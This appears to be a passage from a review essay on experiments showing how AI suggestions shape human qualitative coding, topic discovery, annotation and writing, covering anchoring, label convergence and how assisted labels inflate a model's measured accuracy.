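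The benefit for beginners has somewhat more support. In both shared-model conditions, five of the eight pairs described the coding as smooth and quick. Two participants in condition C said the suggestions showed them how to begin when they didn't know what a code should look like. This helps trainees, even if it also teaches them to code like their partners. Gao and colleagues speculate that experts would rely on the tool less, and call for a study to test this.

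Later papers sometimes overstate the experiment's results. Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, write that it revealed a risk of "shallow agreement", in which researchers converge on the AI's suggestions instead of interpreting the text deeply. The experiment measured how often partners agreed and how many codes they had, but not how deeply they interpreted the text. The suggestions the partners converged on were also their own codes.

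### CollabCoder: the same language model for both coders

*CollabCoder*, a 2024 paper whose team included two of the same researchers, replaced the shared classifier with GPT-3.5. Partners still code independently first, in separate workspaces where GPT suggests codes. When they compare their work, GPT proposes final codes, and it can then sort the agreed codes into groups.

Sixteen people worked in eight pairs. Seven participants had no experience of qualitative analysis and two called themselves experts. Each pair coded 15 book reviews with CollabCoder and 15 with Atlas.ti Web, where the partners coded without AI suggestions but could see each other's codes. The order of the two programs varied between pairs.

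Participants relied heavily on GPT, taking or adapting its suggestions for 76% of their initial codes. They reused their own earlier codes for 6% and wrote the remaining 17% or so themselves. Individual rates varied widely. Five people took every code from GPT, while the members of one pair took 7% and 13%. If partners' choices were otherwise unrelated, multiplying their rates within each pair suggests that both had a code from GPT on roughly 65% of the reviews. The instructions probably contributed to this reliance, since the researchers advised participants to understand the text first and then seek suggestions from GPT.

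Participants' opinions of the tool did not reliably predict how they used it. One of the two experts gave it the lowest rating on nearly every question and worried that researchers would feel that "the code is done for them", yet took all 15 initial codes from GPT. Several other participants said they preferred to read the text before the suggestions to avoid bias, but the researchers saw some beginners depend on GPT anyway. Experts also accepted suggestions to save time when they were unsure what a review meant.

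GPT then supplied 68.5% of the final codes, and in three pairs it supplied all of them. The partners in one of those pairs had also taken every initial code from GPT while working in separate workspaces, so none of their codes originated with either of them. *CollabCoder* describes this pair as having used GPT for "another round of coding" when it was supposed to mediate between two human views.

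Pairs talked for longer with CollabCoder (about 24 minutes) than with Atlas.ti Web (11 minutes), in contrast to the trend with CoAIcoder, and they discussed an average of 15 codes instead of 4.5. CollabCoder shows the partners' codes for every review side by side and prompts them for a decision on each, so disagreements are hard to skip. It also displays a similarity score for each pair of codes. The score is meant to help people find disagreements, but it can become a target. One participant felt "a need to get high similarity on every code", even where two different codes might have been right.

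These results don't show whether GPT narrowed the range of codes. Pairs finished with 15 codes in CollabCoder and an average of 22.9 in Atlas.ti Web, but CollabCoder requires one final code per review, so the total had to be 15. Agreement after discussion was perfect for the same reason. The two programs also differ in so many ways that even a proper count of distinct codes could not have isolated the effect of the suggestions. The study's main contribution here is the acceptance rate, which was high and which CoAIcoder lacks.

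### Later studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used LLMs to repeat the comparison of shared and separate models, but two are similar enough to be useful.

In the 2026 study *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, novice and more experienced researchers coded a five-page interview by hand, then spent another hour on it with an assistant called ChatQDA. Every coder therefore had an unassisted baseline, unlike in the experiment with CoAIcoder. But the AI session always came second, so any new code might come from the suggestions or from the extra hour with the text. Because the participants did not work in teams, the study cannot show whether their codes became more alike.

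In *Effects of Collaboration on the Performance of Interactive Theme Discovery Systems*, Chen, Das and colleagues studied teams using three kinds of AI-assisted tool. They compared people who found themes together in live discussion with people who coded alone and combined their results later. In a poster on the study, Chen, Srinivas and colleagues report that live discussion led to more consistent themes, though the LLM-based experiments showed no significant differences. CoAIcoder found no significant difference between C and D, but this does not necessarily conflict with the poster's finding, because the partners in D never spoke during the first phase. They worked at the same time, and the model passed codes between them.

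A replication with current models would need at least three groups of pairs: one without AI, one in which each partner uses a separate session of the same LLM, and one in which the LLM also receives the partner's codes. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of using a common model, and comparing the last two would show the added effect of the partner's codes. Recording each coder's own label before any suggestion appears would show which ideas the suggestions replaced.

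## Experiments with expert analysts given a machine-made topic list

The coders who tested CoAIcoder were beginners, and Gao and colleagues speculated that experts would rely on suggestions less. Two linked experiments involved experts. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave policy experts suggestions from GPT-4. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure to education research and added a warning about anchoring. Akter worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

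Both experiments have two stages. In topic discovery, which is much like open coding, analysts read a set of documents and list the topics in them. In topic assignment, which is annotation, they mark which topics from an agreed list appear in new material. The aided analysts received a complete topic list from the LLM before they began discovery, whereas CoAIcoder's users saw suggestions only on request.

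### Four policy experts and GPT-4

In the discovery stage of the study by Choi and colleagues, two experts worked alone and two had GPT-4's list.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics found by each expert | 14 and 21 | 14 and 12 |
| Topics in the pair's merged list | 27 | 12 |

The pair aided by GPT-4 had less than half as many topics in their merged list as the unaided pair, but the difference may not be due to GPT-4 alone, because the two pairs merged their lists differently. The unaided pair kept every topic. Their separate lists had 35 topics in total and their merged list had 27, so eight topics were on both lists. The aided pair's merged list was shorter than the list one of them had made alone, so they must have dropped or combined some topics.

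If the aided pair had also kept every topic, they would have had between 14 and 26, depending on how much their lists overlapped. With eight topics in common, like the unaided pair, they would have had 18, a third fewer than the unaided pair's 27. The individual lists differ even less, averaging 17.5 topics unaided and 13 aided, and most of that gap comes from the one expert who found 21. The pruning may be an effect of GPT-4, since people who see a short, tidy list could conclude that the task needs a short list. It may also just reflect those two experts' preferences.

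GPT-4's list lacked five of the topics in the experts' final list, so a team that relied completely on GPT-4's list would have missed them.

In the assignment stage, suggestions raised the experts' average speed from 96 to 225 words a minute, although this average leaves out one of the four experts. GPT-4 also seemed more accurate when Choi and colleagues judged it against experts who had seen its suggestions. Its precision, the share of its topic assignments that the experts also made, was 71.4% against these experts and 44.0% against unaided experts.

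The experts' labels had moved closer to GPT-4's between the two comparisons, although GPT-4 itself had not improved. Out of every 100 topics that GPT-4 assigned, unaided experts would have assigned about 44 and aided experts about 71, so the suggestions apparently changed the experts' decision on about 27. It would take a blind judge, like the verifier in the study by Liu and colleagues, to tell which of these changes were useful corrections and which were doubtful labels that an expert let pass.

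Research teams often evaluate an LLM by having experts correct its output and counting how much they leave unchanged. The gap between 44% and 71% shows how much this method can overstate the LLM's performance.

### Six analysts, with and without a warning

Akter and colleagues used 23 improvement plans by school principals in Missouri. Six analysts read the same 11 plans. Two worked unaided, two received a list of eight topics from GPT-4o-mini, and two received the same list with a prominent warning.

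The warning explained anchoring and said the researchers had found evidence of it in people who received LLM suggestions. It told the analysts that the suggestions might reduce "the diversity and originality of the Final Topic List" and asked them to be "extra critical". The warning was strong because it told the analysts exactly what effect the researchers were looking for.

After reading alone, the two analysts in each pair spent 30 minutes agreeing on a list. All six analysts then met for an hour and settled on a final list of 13 topics.

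| | LLM | Unaided pair | Aided pair | Warned pair | Final list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topics | 8 | 15 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Topics shared with the LLM's list | – | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The aided pair had about half as many topics as the unaided pair, which is close to what Choi and colleagues found. The unaided pair's list was also more specific, with separate entries for "State Assessment" and "Localized Assessment" where the LLM's list had only "Student Assessment and Achievement".

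The overlap with the LLM's list is harder to interpret. Akter and colleagues report it as a percentage of each pair's list: 27% for the unaided pair, 38% for the aided pair and 64% for the warned pair. They take the increase as a sign that suggestions led analysts to propose fewer topics and stay closer to the LLM's. But the aided pair shared only three topics with the LLM, one fewer than the unaided pair, and their percentage is higher only because their list was shorter. Strict matching may miss some copying, though. The aided pair's "School Assessment and Achievement" differs from the LLM's label by one word.

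The warned pair kept seven of the LLM's eight topics, more than anyone else, and had four others. Perhaps the warning made them look for topics the LLM had missed without making them doubt the ones it suggested. If so, a warning could help a team worried about lost variety by adding topics to its list. But each condition had only two people, so one unusually thorough analyst could account for the difference between 8 topics and 11.

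### What the group discussion restored

The hour-long meeting undid much of the LLM's influence on the list. Only four of the 13 final topics matched the LLM's directly. Another four came from splitting two of its broad topics, such as "Curriculum and Instruction", each into two. The analysts dropped "Education" and "School Improvement Planning" as too broad for a study of school improvement plans.

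The remaining five topics had no counterpart in the LLM's list: classroom management, classroom environment, college and career readiness, graduation, and attendance. Akter and colleagues describe such topics as nuanced or specific to the context. That fits graduation, which unaided analysts later found in fewer than 2% of passages, but not attendance, which they found in about 31%. Attendance was the second most common topic, after academic goals, so an analyst could not have relied on the LLM's list to cover even the main themes.

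Discussion can restore a topic only if someone has noticed it. Two of the six analysts had never seen the LLM's list, and the group could draw on their 15 topics throughout the discussion. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if all six had started from the LLM's list, as a team sharing one tool might. The aided analysts contributed some topics of their own, so a meeting without the unaided pair might still have restored some of the missing topics. In CoAIcoder, too, the difference in the number of codes disappeared after discussion, even though both partners had used the shared model.

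The meeting also took time and removed some detail. An unaided analyst took about 6.4 minutes to read a plan, or 70 minutes for all 11, and then spent 90 minutes in the two discussions. The final list had two fewer topics than the unaided pair's, and the two kinds of assessment that the pair had separated became one topic again.

### Assigning topics after a warning

For the second stage, Akter and colleagues divided each of the 12 remaining plans into three passages. Five analysts marked which of the 13 topics appeared in each passage. Each of them did four plans unaided, four with suggestions, and four with suggestions and the warning.

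| | Unaided | Aided | Warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the LLM | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Kappa between analysts, average | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Kappa, first pair | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Kappa, second pair | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| LLM's precision, judged against the analysts | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Suggestions brought the analysts closer to the LLM and, on average, to each other. The LLM's measured precision also rose, as it had in the earlier study. The warning barely changed any of these averages. If the warning had worked, agreement with the LLM should have fallen back towards 55%, but it fell by only two points.

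The average kappas combine two pairs of analysts whose results differed greatly. With suggestions, kappa rose by 0.24 for the first pair and by only 0.04 for the second. With the warning, the first pair had its highest kappa and the second pair its lowest. Each figure comes from 12 passages, and each pair worked on different plans in each condition, so some of the changes may be due to the plans. The rise in agreement with the LLM is more reliable because it is larger than the changes in the second pair's kappa and draws on all five analysts.

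One likely reason the warning had little effect is that it gave the analysts nothing to compare the suggestions with. Analysts who know a suggestion may be misleading, but haven't yet formed their own opinion of the passage, can't tell how far to correct for it. The instruction to "be extra critical" also didn't give them a specific task. An analyst can follow it by carefully rereading the suggested topics and finding each one defensible, without ever looking for topics missing from the list.

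Akter and colleagues also tested whether suggestions changed how often analysts used each of the 13 topics. They found no statistically significant change for any topic and concluded that topic identification had stayed stable. However, the test could have missed a sizeable effect. Unaided analysts assigned the academic assessments topic to about 20% of passages, and the estimates were so uncertain that only a change of about 13 percentage points would have been significant. The test also measured only how often analysts used each topic, not which passages they assigned it to.

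The estimates contain one hint in favour of the warning. Their sum across the 13 topics is the average number of topics assigned to each passage: 1.9 by unaided analysts, 1.25 by the LLM, 1.7 by aided analysts and 2.0 by warned analysts. Aided analysts used fewer topics than unaided analysts, as the LLM did, while warned analysts used about as many. This resembles the discovery stage, where the warned pair kept the LLM's topics and found others. Akter and colleagues did not test these totals, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

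### Speed, practice and the order of the tasks

The second study did not find the speed gain seen in the first. With suggestions but no warning, its analysts assigned topics slightly more slowly than they did alone. In the discovery stage, the aided and unaided pairs took about the same time per plan. Akter and colleagues suggest that the analysts used the time they saved to check the suggestions against their own judgement. If so, the lack of a speed gain reflects their care, although their agreement with the LLM still rose by 19 percentage points.

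Analysts were fastest when warned, at 90 words a minute. Akter and colleagues suspect that they were relying on the LLM despite the warning. Practice would be a simpler explanation, because every analyst worked unaided first, then with suggestions, and then with the warning. Before they reached the last four plans, they had already applied the same 13 topics to eight others.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled techniques of social influence in a set of texts were significantly quicker when they labelled the same texts again, but their agreement hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, and even among experts it rose only from 0.383 to 0.405. The tasks differ, but this suggests that practice could explain the warned analysts' speed more easily than the rise in average kappa from 0.57 to 0.71.

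The fixed order also makes it harder to judge the warning's effect from the second stage. Tired analysts might accept more suggestions, which would hide a benefit of the warning. Those who had already used the suggestions on four plans might also have formed a habit that a warning could no longer change. A fairer test would give some analysts the warning before they saw any suggestions.

### Would newer models change the result?

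The two experiments involved ten analysts in two fields and used models that are now old. A newer LLM might not have left out attendance, and a longer, more specific list would leave fewer topics for the experts to miss.

Recent comparisons suggest that LLMs still tend to group material broadly. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a trained researcher developed 65 detailed codes and the LLMs developed 22. The researcher's codes covered everything in the LLMs' list except one heading, "Ethical Considerations". In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, the LLM assigned more codes per segment than a human analyst did (2.33 against 1.85), but grouped them into fewer and much larger themes. A tool can therefore suggest many codes for each passage and still produce a short list of topics for the team.

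No larger experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how experts work on topic lists with and without a current model's suggestions. Newer studies usually compare the model with experts instead. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet with human analysts on a focus-group transcript, and *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* compared six LLMs with three experienced qualitative researchers. Such studies can show whether a model's list is good, but not what experts do when given it.

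### Evidence from pathologists and radiologists

*iSight* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment, though with fixed categories instead of open-ended topics. Pathologists rated images of stained tissue for the location, intensity and quantity of the stain, first alone and then with the chance to revise their answers after seeing an AI's prediction. Their average kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.70, and their accuracy rose too, so at least some of the convergence was towards correct answers. Because the same pathologists rated the same images both times, the rise can't come from differences between people or images, which complicate the results of both topic studies.

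*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these expert studies by number of documents, and it found almost no effect on agreement. Two pathologists extracted facts from 893 cancer reports by editing an LLM's draft, and also labelled 196 of the reports without one. Across 93 comparisons, split by pathologist, type of cancer and kind of fact, kappa was the same with and without the draft in 72, higher with it in 14 and lower in 7. The average difference was 0.015. Both pathologists co-wrote the paper and knew why they were relabelling the reports, which may have made them more careful than usual.

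The task probably explains much of the difference. A pathology report usually states which operation the patient had, so an expert can check a suggestion in seconds and has little reason to disagree with a colleague. A set of school plans doesn't state the right number of topics, which leaves experts more room to disagree. Even when experts choose from a fixed list, their agreement varies greatly from text to text. Nakamura and colleagues found that subject experts gave the same answer 93% of the time on political texts that LLMs agreed about, but only 60% of the time on texts that LLMs disagreed about. A shared suggestion can hardly raise agreement on the first kind of text, but it could replace much real disagreement on the second. An average over all the texts would make that effect look smaller.

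Expertise gives some protection against bad suggestions, but the best direct evidence suggests it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the 40 later ones were wrong, which may be a higher error rate than a working system would have.

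Rating a mammogram differs from interpreting a text. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied crowd workers, so it does not show whether specialists would be better at resisting an LLM's labels.

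## Experiments with annotators who review machine labels

Crowd workers produce many of the labels that researchers use to train and test models, and they now often start from a machine's answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a shift from people writing labels to verifying them. Both the practice of reviewing machine labels and the worry about it are much older than LLMs.

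### Correcting a parser

Linguists who build collections of grammatically labelled sentences have long had people correct labels produced by software. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) recount in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* how the creators of the Penn Treebank, for years the standard English collection, justified this in 1993. Annotators who marked parts of speech from scratch agreed on 92.8% of words, while those who corrected a program's output agreed on 96.5%. The corrected labels also seemed more accurate. Projects in German, French and Arabic copied the method.

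Berzak and colleagues suspected that annotators who correct a program's labels drift towards those labels. They tested this with five trained students and 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The students marked each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two, such as subject or object. A program that works out these relations is called a parser. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and a second corrected the first student's labels. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. Nobody told the students where the labels they were correcting came from.

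This produced three sets of supposedly correct answers. Berzak and colleagues scored both parsers against each set, counting the share of words with the right link and the right relation:

| Answers used for scoring | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human answers, but each outscored the other when its own corrected output served as the answer key. Each also scored higher against the other's corrected output than against the human answers. The parsers made some of the same choices, and the students left many of those choices unchanged.

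A fifth student then ranked the versions without knowing their sources and usually preferred the human one. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, where a student had approved an answer that only one parser gave. It was only 52% to 58% where both parsers gave the same answer, so most of the harm came from answers specific to one parser. The comparison somewhat favours the human version, because two people had worked on it and only one on each of the others.

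Colleagues' labels may influence annotators in a similar way. Students who corrected another student's labels on learners' essays left the link and relation unchanged for 94.8% of words. In a separate test on newspaper sentences, two students working independently agreed on 88.3%. The essays are unlikely to have been easier to label than the newspaper sentences, because they contain learners' mistakes.

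Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a more accurate parser. Four annotators labelled Czech translations of newspaper text, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting the parser's output, and none saw the same text twice. With no other help, they labelled 95.0% of words correctly when correcting the parser and 94.5% when starting from scratch, a difference well within the margin of error. Correcting was much faster, and agreement on the relations rose from a kappa of 0.96 to 0.99. The researchers accept that the parser probably influenced the annotators, but they found no loss of accuracy. They built their answer key by settling differences between all four annotators' versions, so it could contain any mistake that all four had made.

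The parser's accuracy probably explains much of the contrast. In tests before the experiment, it analysed about 91% of words correctly, compared with 82% for the parsers in the earlier study. Czech grammar also has fairly settled rules, so most of the disagreement the parser removed probably came from mistakes.

### Five annotators for each quotation

Annotators have more room for legitimate disagreement when they interpret what people say about their lives. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, tested LLM suggestions on this kind of material. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers.

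The texts were 200 quotations from conversations in New York about the pandemic and 200 from conversations in Boston about problems in marginalised communities. Community organisations helped write a codebook for each city. New York's had 20 labels, including "Employers" for passages in which someone's workplace influenced a decision about health. Five people annotated each quotation in each condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

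A control group for each city saw no suggestions. Three New York groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another as the same line with "from AI" added, and the third as highlighted options on the form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text version with Llama 3.1 70B in New York and with GPT-4 in Boston to check whether the results depended on the model or codebook.

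One New York speaker praised a local organisation: "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that". GPT-4 suggested the label "Employers". In the quotation, the speaker mentions jobs but not a health decision, so a careful annotator could reject the label, though one in a hurry might well accept it.

The main measure was the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also gave. The results for New York are below, with the range covering the three ways of showing suggestions.

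| Annotators who gave the suggested label | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Llama's suggestions had a weaker effect on the majority labels, which included 65% of them.

Individual annotators followed the suggestions less often than the majority labels indicate. The share of suggested labels that the average annotator gave is the sum of the shares given by at least one, two, three, four and five annotators, divided by five. The table lacks the first two shares, but neither can be below the third or above 100%. The average annotator therefore gave between 65% and 78% of the suggested labels when shown the suggestions, compared with between 30% and 54% without them. On average, annotators who saw the suggestions turned down at least a fifth of them, but other annotators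 outvoted many of these refusals.

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. They rated the suggestions about equally helpful in all three formats, and the majority accepted more than four in five in each. People who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed the source, so this does not show how they would treat a named colleague's suggestions. Highlighting had a clearer effect on consensus. The five annotators unanimously chose 38% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, compared with 8% in the control group.

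The suggestions did not save time. Annotators in New York spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. They spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which the control group was not asked. The New York annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task and the community, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding. Those questions would not have revealed a subtle gain or loss because they were easy. Schroeder and colleagues had chosen quotations on which nearly everyone agreed.

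GPT-4's suggestions raised the count of one label enough that a finding would have changed. Without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in 200 quotations, the fewest of the three personal motivations in the New York codebook. With the suggestions shown as plain text, it appeared 19 times, tying for second with "Getting back to normal". A health department reading the first set of labels would conclude that evidence seldom influenced people's decisions about vaccination, while one reading the second might decide to publish more data.

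### How GPT-4's score rose

Schroeder and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose GPT-4 gives a label to 20 quotations, and unaided annotators give it to 10, including 8 of those 20. If the annotators' labels count as correct, precision is 8/20, recall is 8/10 and F1 is 0.53. Now suppose other annotators see GPT-4's suggestions, accept 16 of them and add one quotation that GPT-4 missed. If their labels count as correct instead, precision is 16/20, recall is 16/17 and F1 is 0.86, although GPT-4's labels are the same.

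The real scores moved in much the same way. Averaged over the 20 New York labels, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the majority vote of unaided annotators and 0.79 against the majority vote of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. A team that had only the labels from assisted annotators could reasonably decide that the model was good enough to work alone, even though the model's suggestions had influenced those labels.

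The increase varied by label. GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" stayed at 0.81 because people and the model already largely agreed about when to use that label. The score for "Reflections on the conversation" rose only from 0.13 to 0.40, so annotators did not always follow GPT-4.

Testing a different model on the AI-assisted labels would not fully solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people, so labels biased towards one model's answers would probably inflate the other's score too, as happened with the two parsers.

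The unaided score is also an imperfect measure of the model's accuracy. Agreement between crowd workers on these labels was low to medium, and a model that read every quotation correctly would still lose marks whenever the majority was wrong. But the people who produced the unaided labels had not seen the answers being tested. Choi and colleagues' policy experts produced a similar jump in GPT-4's precision, so the problem is not confined to crowd workers.

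### Why agreement stops being evidence

Agreement between independent annotators is useful evidence that a label is correct, because two people rarely make the same mistake by chance. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time and there are four wrong labels, each equally likely. They would agree on 65% of items, and one in 65 of those agreements would be a shared mistake.

Now suppose both annotators see the same suggestion, which is also right 80% of the time. Each accepts it without thinking on 70% of items and decides alone on the rest, where their mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

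| | No suggestions | Shared suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of each annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between the two | 65% | 82% |
| Matches in which both are wrong | 1 in 65 | 1 in 8 |

Agreement has risen by 17 percentage points, but accuracy has not changed. Many teams clean their data by discussing disagreements, but this would not expose the shared mistakes because they don't review items on which everyone agrees.

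Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, point out that earlier studies may have overestimated the quality of corrected machine labels because they measured it by agreement. They also cite evidence that mistakes in corrected machine labels follow a pattern, while those of unaided annotators are more random. Mistakes in one direction can produce a false result, whereas random mistakes mostly make a real one harder to detect.

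When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague codebook, agreement more than doubled, and they didn't have to discard anyone's reading. Munir and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that high agreement scores require a team to eliminate divergent annotators or labels. Their objection does apply when annotators agree because they were given a common answer.

### Labels that people had missed

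Annotators in New York may have accepted some labels that they would otherwise have overlooked. They had 20 options to consider for every quotation, and a label needed at least three votes out of five to count. A passing mention of a scientific study could easily get fewer than three, so the count of 19 for "Basing decisions on data" may be more accurate than the count of 4.

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, found omissions of this kind at the language-learning company Duolingo. Its annotators had marked short texts in many languages for what each text implied about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. When the company revised its guidelines and rechecked some of the texts, more than 90% of the original labels were correct for eight of the nine attributes (precision), but annotators had often missed about half of the cases (recall of about 0.5). An LLM caught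 some of these, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

These figures probably exaggerate how much people miss in ordinary work. The Duolingo team rechecked texts on which the LLM and the annotators disagreed, where omissions would be most common. The guidelines had also changed since the original work, partly with the help of an LLM, so some "omissions" may have been correct under the old rules. Still, omission is a real weakness of human annotation, and suggestions may be a good remedy. The team showed the LLM's answers only after annotators had made a first judgement, which the New York experiment did not do.

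The New York experiment cannot show how many of the added labels were corrections, because nobody judged the disputed labels blind, as Berzak and colleagues' fifth student did for grammar. It also did not measure the spread of labels directly. The annotators' labels moved towards GPT-4's, but a rare label became nearly five times as common, which on its own would make the distribution more even. The suggestions came from models released in 2023 and 2024. Current models would probably make fewer plain mistakes, but they would still have to suggest one reading when a quotation supports two.

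### Annotators who used more labels with help

In one experiment, machine suggestions seem to have increased the variety of trained annotators' labels. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, used FrameNet, a system for labelling the background scene, or frame, that a word brings to mind. The same sale can be framed as buying or selling, and the Brazilian version they used has 1,429 frames. Five annotators labelled transcripts of Brazilian television news from scratch, then revised a language model's labels on transcripts they had not seen.

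Annotators used an average of 80.9 different frames per transcript when revising machine labels and 67.9 when starting from scratch. The model alone used 52.7. Belcavello and colleagues conclude that the suggestions increased variety and preserved human judgement.

Most of the increase came from annotators covering more text. For three of the 12 transcripts, the from-scratch version has labels on far fewer sentences than the revised one, in one case 3 instead of 20. For the other nine, the two versions differ by at most one labeled sentence, and the averages are nearly the same, at 76.1 frames from scratch and 77.6 with suggestions. The suggestions helped annotators label sentences they might have skipped, but there is little sign that the suggestions led them to new readings of the same sentence.

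The result is still evidence against the simple view that machine suggestions narrow human labels, because the annotators kept their full range while correcting a model with a much smaller one. They accepted only 6.6% of its labels unchanged, but this figure understates how much they relied on it. The model usually left out parts of a scene, such as who was buying, and an annotator who kept the frame and filled in the missing parts counted as having changed the label. Annotators' labels also moved closer to the model's output when they started from it, with similarity rising from 0.63 to 0.78.

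The study is small, and its annotators are also co-authors. Each transcript had one annotator per condition, so the study can't show whether machine labels make two people's annotations more alike. Belcavello and colleagues also describe an earlier FrameNet experiment, by Rehbein and colleagues in 2009, in which annotators made the same kinds of mistakes with and without machine labels. Neither experiment found that machine labels saved much time.

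### Planting mistakes in the suggestions

Researchers can test how well people resist bad suggestions by planting mistakes in them. Beck and colleagues did this with 2,784 crowd workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports. Each table came with a value "according to the AI", which the researchers had written themselves. After three opening tables, everyone saw the same seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a correct one.

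Annotators caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of numbers that broke a rule about which emissions to count. Anchoring could explain the low rate, but the rules were also hard. On one table, the suggested value was correct for a technical reason, and 79% of annotators rejected it. Every annotator saw suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestions from the difficulty of the task.

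The experiment by Beck and colleagues does show that effort matters, because they randomly assigned how much effort it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the annotators had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the other half only had to reject it. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more mistakes but also made fewer needless changes. Overall accuracy stayed between 66% and 68%. This fits the theory that people accept a default to save effort, though the effect was small.

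A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, the sceptics caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. A team of AI enthusiasts might therefore accept the same wrong labels and show high agreement on them.

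The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The report notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The FrameNet linguists, who put their names to the results, differ in all three respects from anonymous crowd workers paid for half an hour's work.

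## Experiments in writing and idea generation, and the meta-analyses

Few experiments have tested AI suggestions on coders and annotators, but many more have tested them on people who write stories and essays or think up products. When annotators converge on a suggested label, the suggestion may have corrected some of their mistakes. A short story has no correct answer, so if assisted writers produce more similar stories, corrected mistakes can't be the reason.

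### Four early experiments

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by unassisted writers. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand.

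The assisted stories were also more similar to one another. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could request one idea and by 0.72 when they could request five. The unassisted stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Letting writers request five ideas instead of one therefore did little to prevent the convergence.

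*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) found that essays became significantly more alike when people wrote with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with GPT-3 itself. In the experiment, 38 hired writers produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, working alone or with one of the two models. The effects differed although writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it. The average overlap between the key points of two essays on the same topic was 0.154 without AI, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT.

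How much variety a group loses therefore depends on how varied the suggestions are as well as how often writers accept them. InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied than GPT-3's. The text that the writers typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the loss came mainly from InstructGPT's text. InstructGPT is the better guide to current tools because developers now train nearly all chatbots on human feedback, as InstructGPT was.

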